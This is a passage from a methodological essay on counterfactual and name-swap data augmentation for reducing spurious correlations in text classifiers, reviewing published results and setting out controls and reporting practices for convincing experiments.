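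Another weakness of the method is that it keeps an edited text if the model itself predicts the intended label. If that prediction is wrong, the text enters the training data with the wrong label. These edits are meant to change the label, unlike name swaps, but the filter Zeng and colleagues used on swaps also depended on a model's own predictions.

The mixture of original and edited texts also affects ordinary test accuracy. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for two-word phrases that predict a label in inference data, such as "nobody is", which appeared only in pairs labelled contradiction. A language model edited the other sentence in each pair to change the label, so that the phrase no longer predicted it. Román Jaimes then took ELECTRA-Small, a 2020 model, already trained on the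 ordinary data, and fine-tuned it in two ways. Consistency is the share of test pairs for which the model classifies both the original and the edited version correctly.

| Further training | Ordinary accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edited examples and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an equal number of random originals | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Adding ordinary examples, resampled for each pass through the data, recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to forgetting, but the change in label frequencies is another possible cause. No edited example had the label "neutral", so neutral examples made up only a sixth of the special training set, compared with a third of ordinary data. A model trained on that set would learn to predict "neutral" less often. Fixed-label swaps don't change the label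 frequencies unless the program rejects more copies with one label than with another.

### Gains from more training

With very little data, extra copies of the training examples can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (Piedboeuf and Langlais, 2024) compared several kinds of augmentation with repeating the original examples. They fine-tuned BERT on five tasks, including film-review sentiment and irony detection, with about 10 or 20 labelled examples. The table gives scores averaged over 15 runs, using accuracy for two-class tasks and F1 for the rest.

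| Training data | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Originals repeated | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| With random word edits | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| With copies translated into German and back | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| With new examples written by GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| With more real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Training on edited copies of the original examples helped no more than training on repeated ones. Piedboeuf and Langlais argue that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, so extra copies helped mainly by giving the model more training steps. When they trained for longer and chose the settings more carefully, BERT's score without augmentation rose from a published 52.9 to 60.6 on film reviews and from 48.6 to 66.8 on classifying spoken commands. These gains were larger than those the earlier studies had reported for augmentation.

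Extra training steps had the clearest effect with several hundred examples but only four to eight passes through the data. Repeating the examples raised the average score from 75.8 to 78.6, while the best method of editing them reached 77.8. None of these edits was a name swap, and the experiments covered only short texts and one model. Even so, extra training may explain part of the gains from name swaps in taggers trained on a few hundred sentences.

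Extra copies can also help by adding variety. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using the inference pairs that crowd workers had rewritten for Kaushik and colleagues. They trained RoBERTa separately on 1,700 original pairs, on 8,300 pairs that included those originals and their rewrites, and on each of five random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs. They evaluated the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with more varied sources.

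Training on the rewrites worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The rewrites were also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary samples. On pairs with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added, training on the rewrites did worse than either alternative. Part of the reason may be a weakness Joshi and He described, in which flipping the label can cancel out genuine evidence that the rewrite left unchanged.

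However, MNLI isn't a very good test of whether the rewrites removed shortcuts. Its creators collected it in much the same way as the training data, so it may contain the same spurious correlations. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava found that "never" also predicts contradiction in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 2.86. A model that stopped relying on such words would not gain accuracy on MNLI by doing so. Huang and colleagues found that all their models scored below 3% on a harder set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as word overlap, so the rewrites hadn't stopped the models from relying on those shortcuts.

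They conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay people for rewrites if new examples take the same time to write. This argument is weaker for entity replacement, because a program can make thousands of swaps for almost nothing. A company deciding whether to use swaps can reasonably compare a model trained on the originals with one trained on the originals plus swaps. A researcher who wants to know whether breaking the correlation caused the improvement needs a stricter comparison.

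### What a convincing experiment needs

The most important addition is a control training set as large as the augmented one, used for the same number of training steps. Repeating the original texts controls for the amount of training but not for the variety of names or traces of editing. A better control would also swap names, but draw each new name from texts with the same label. With one such copy of every review added, actor A's 90 positive and 10 negative reviews would become about 180 and 20, still a ratio of 9 to 1. If swaps that ignore the label reduce reliance on names and same-label swaps don't, the likely reason is that the former break the correlation between names and labels.

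| Added to the originals | More training | New names in old texts | Weaker link between name and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated originals | Yes | No | No |
| Swaps matched on the label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swaps that ignore the label | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The experiment also needs several random seeds, because results on difficult cases vary more than ordinary accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava defined the comment groups by a simple list of predictive words, the standard deviation over three runs was 1.0 points for average accuracy and 6.9 points for accuracy on the worst category. The mean worst-category accuracy over three runs therefore has a standard error of about 4 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take almost 50 runs. Huang and colleagues did 20 runs for each training set.

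Some of the test names should be absent from both the original training data and the replacement pool, because the model may have learned to ignore only the names it saw during training. The test should also include the old names in texts with the opposite label, to show directly whether the original shortcut is gone. Ideally, the new names are about as well known as the old ones, so that difficulty with obscure names isn't mistaken for reliance on a shortcut.

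Researchers should report both average and worst-case accuracy. Suppose two models are tested on texts that each appear with ten different names, and both classify 95% of the renamed texts correctly. The first fails on the same 5% of texts whatever the name, so it gets 95% of texts right under all ten names. The second fails at random on 5% of the renamed texts, so it gets only about 60% of the original texts right under all ten names. The average hides this difference, while reporting only the worst case, as ENTRE does, exaggerates the second model's errors.

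Finally, the results should cover each class separately, since gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. When Grunenwald and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 75 to 100, the ACAC fell from 6.1 to 4.9, but both classes became more sensitive to the name.

The same check matters for toxic comments, because a moderator would need to know both how often a model wrongly flags harmless comments and how often it misses abuse. With one debiasing method, Ravuru and Srivastava compared groups chosen by their program with groups based on the simple word list. With their program's groups, the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities but missed more toxic comments about each.
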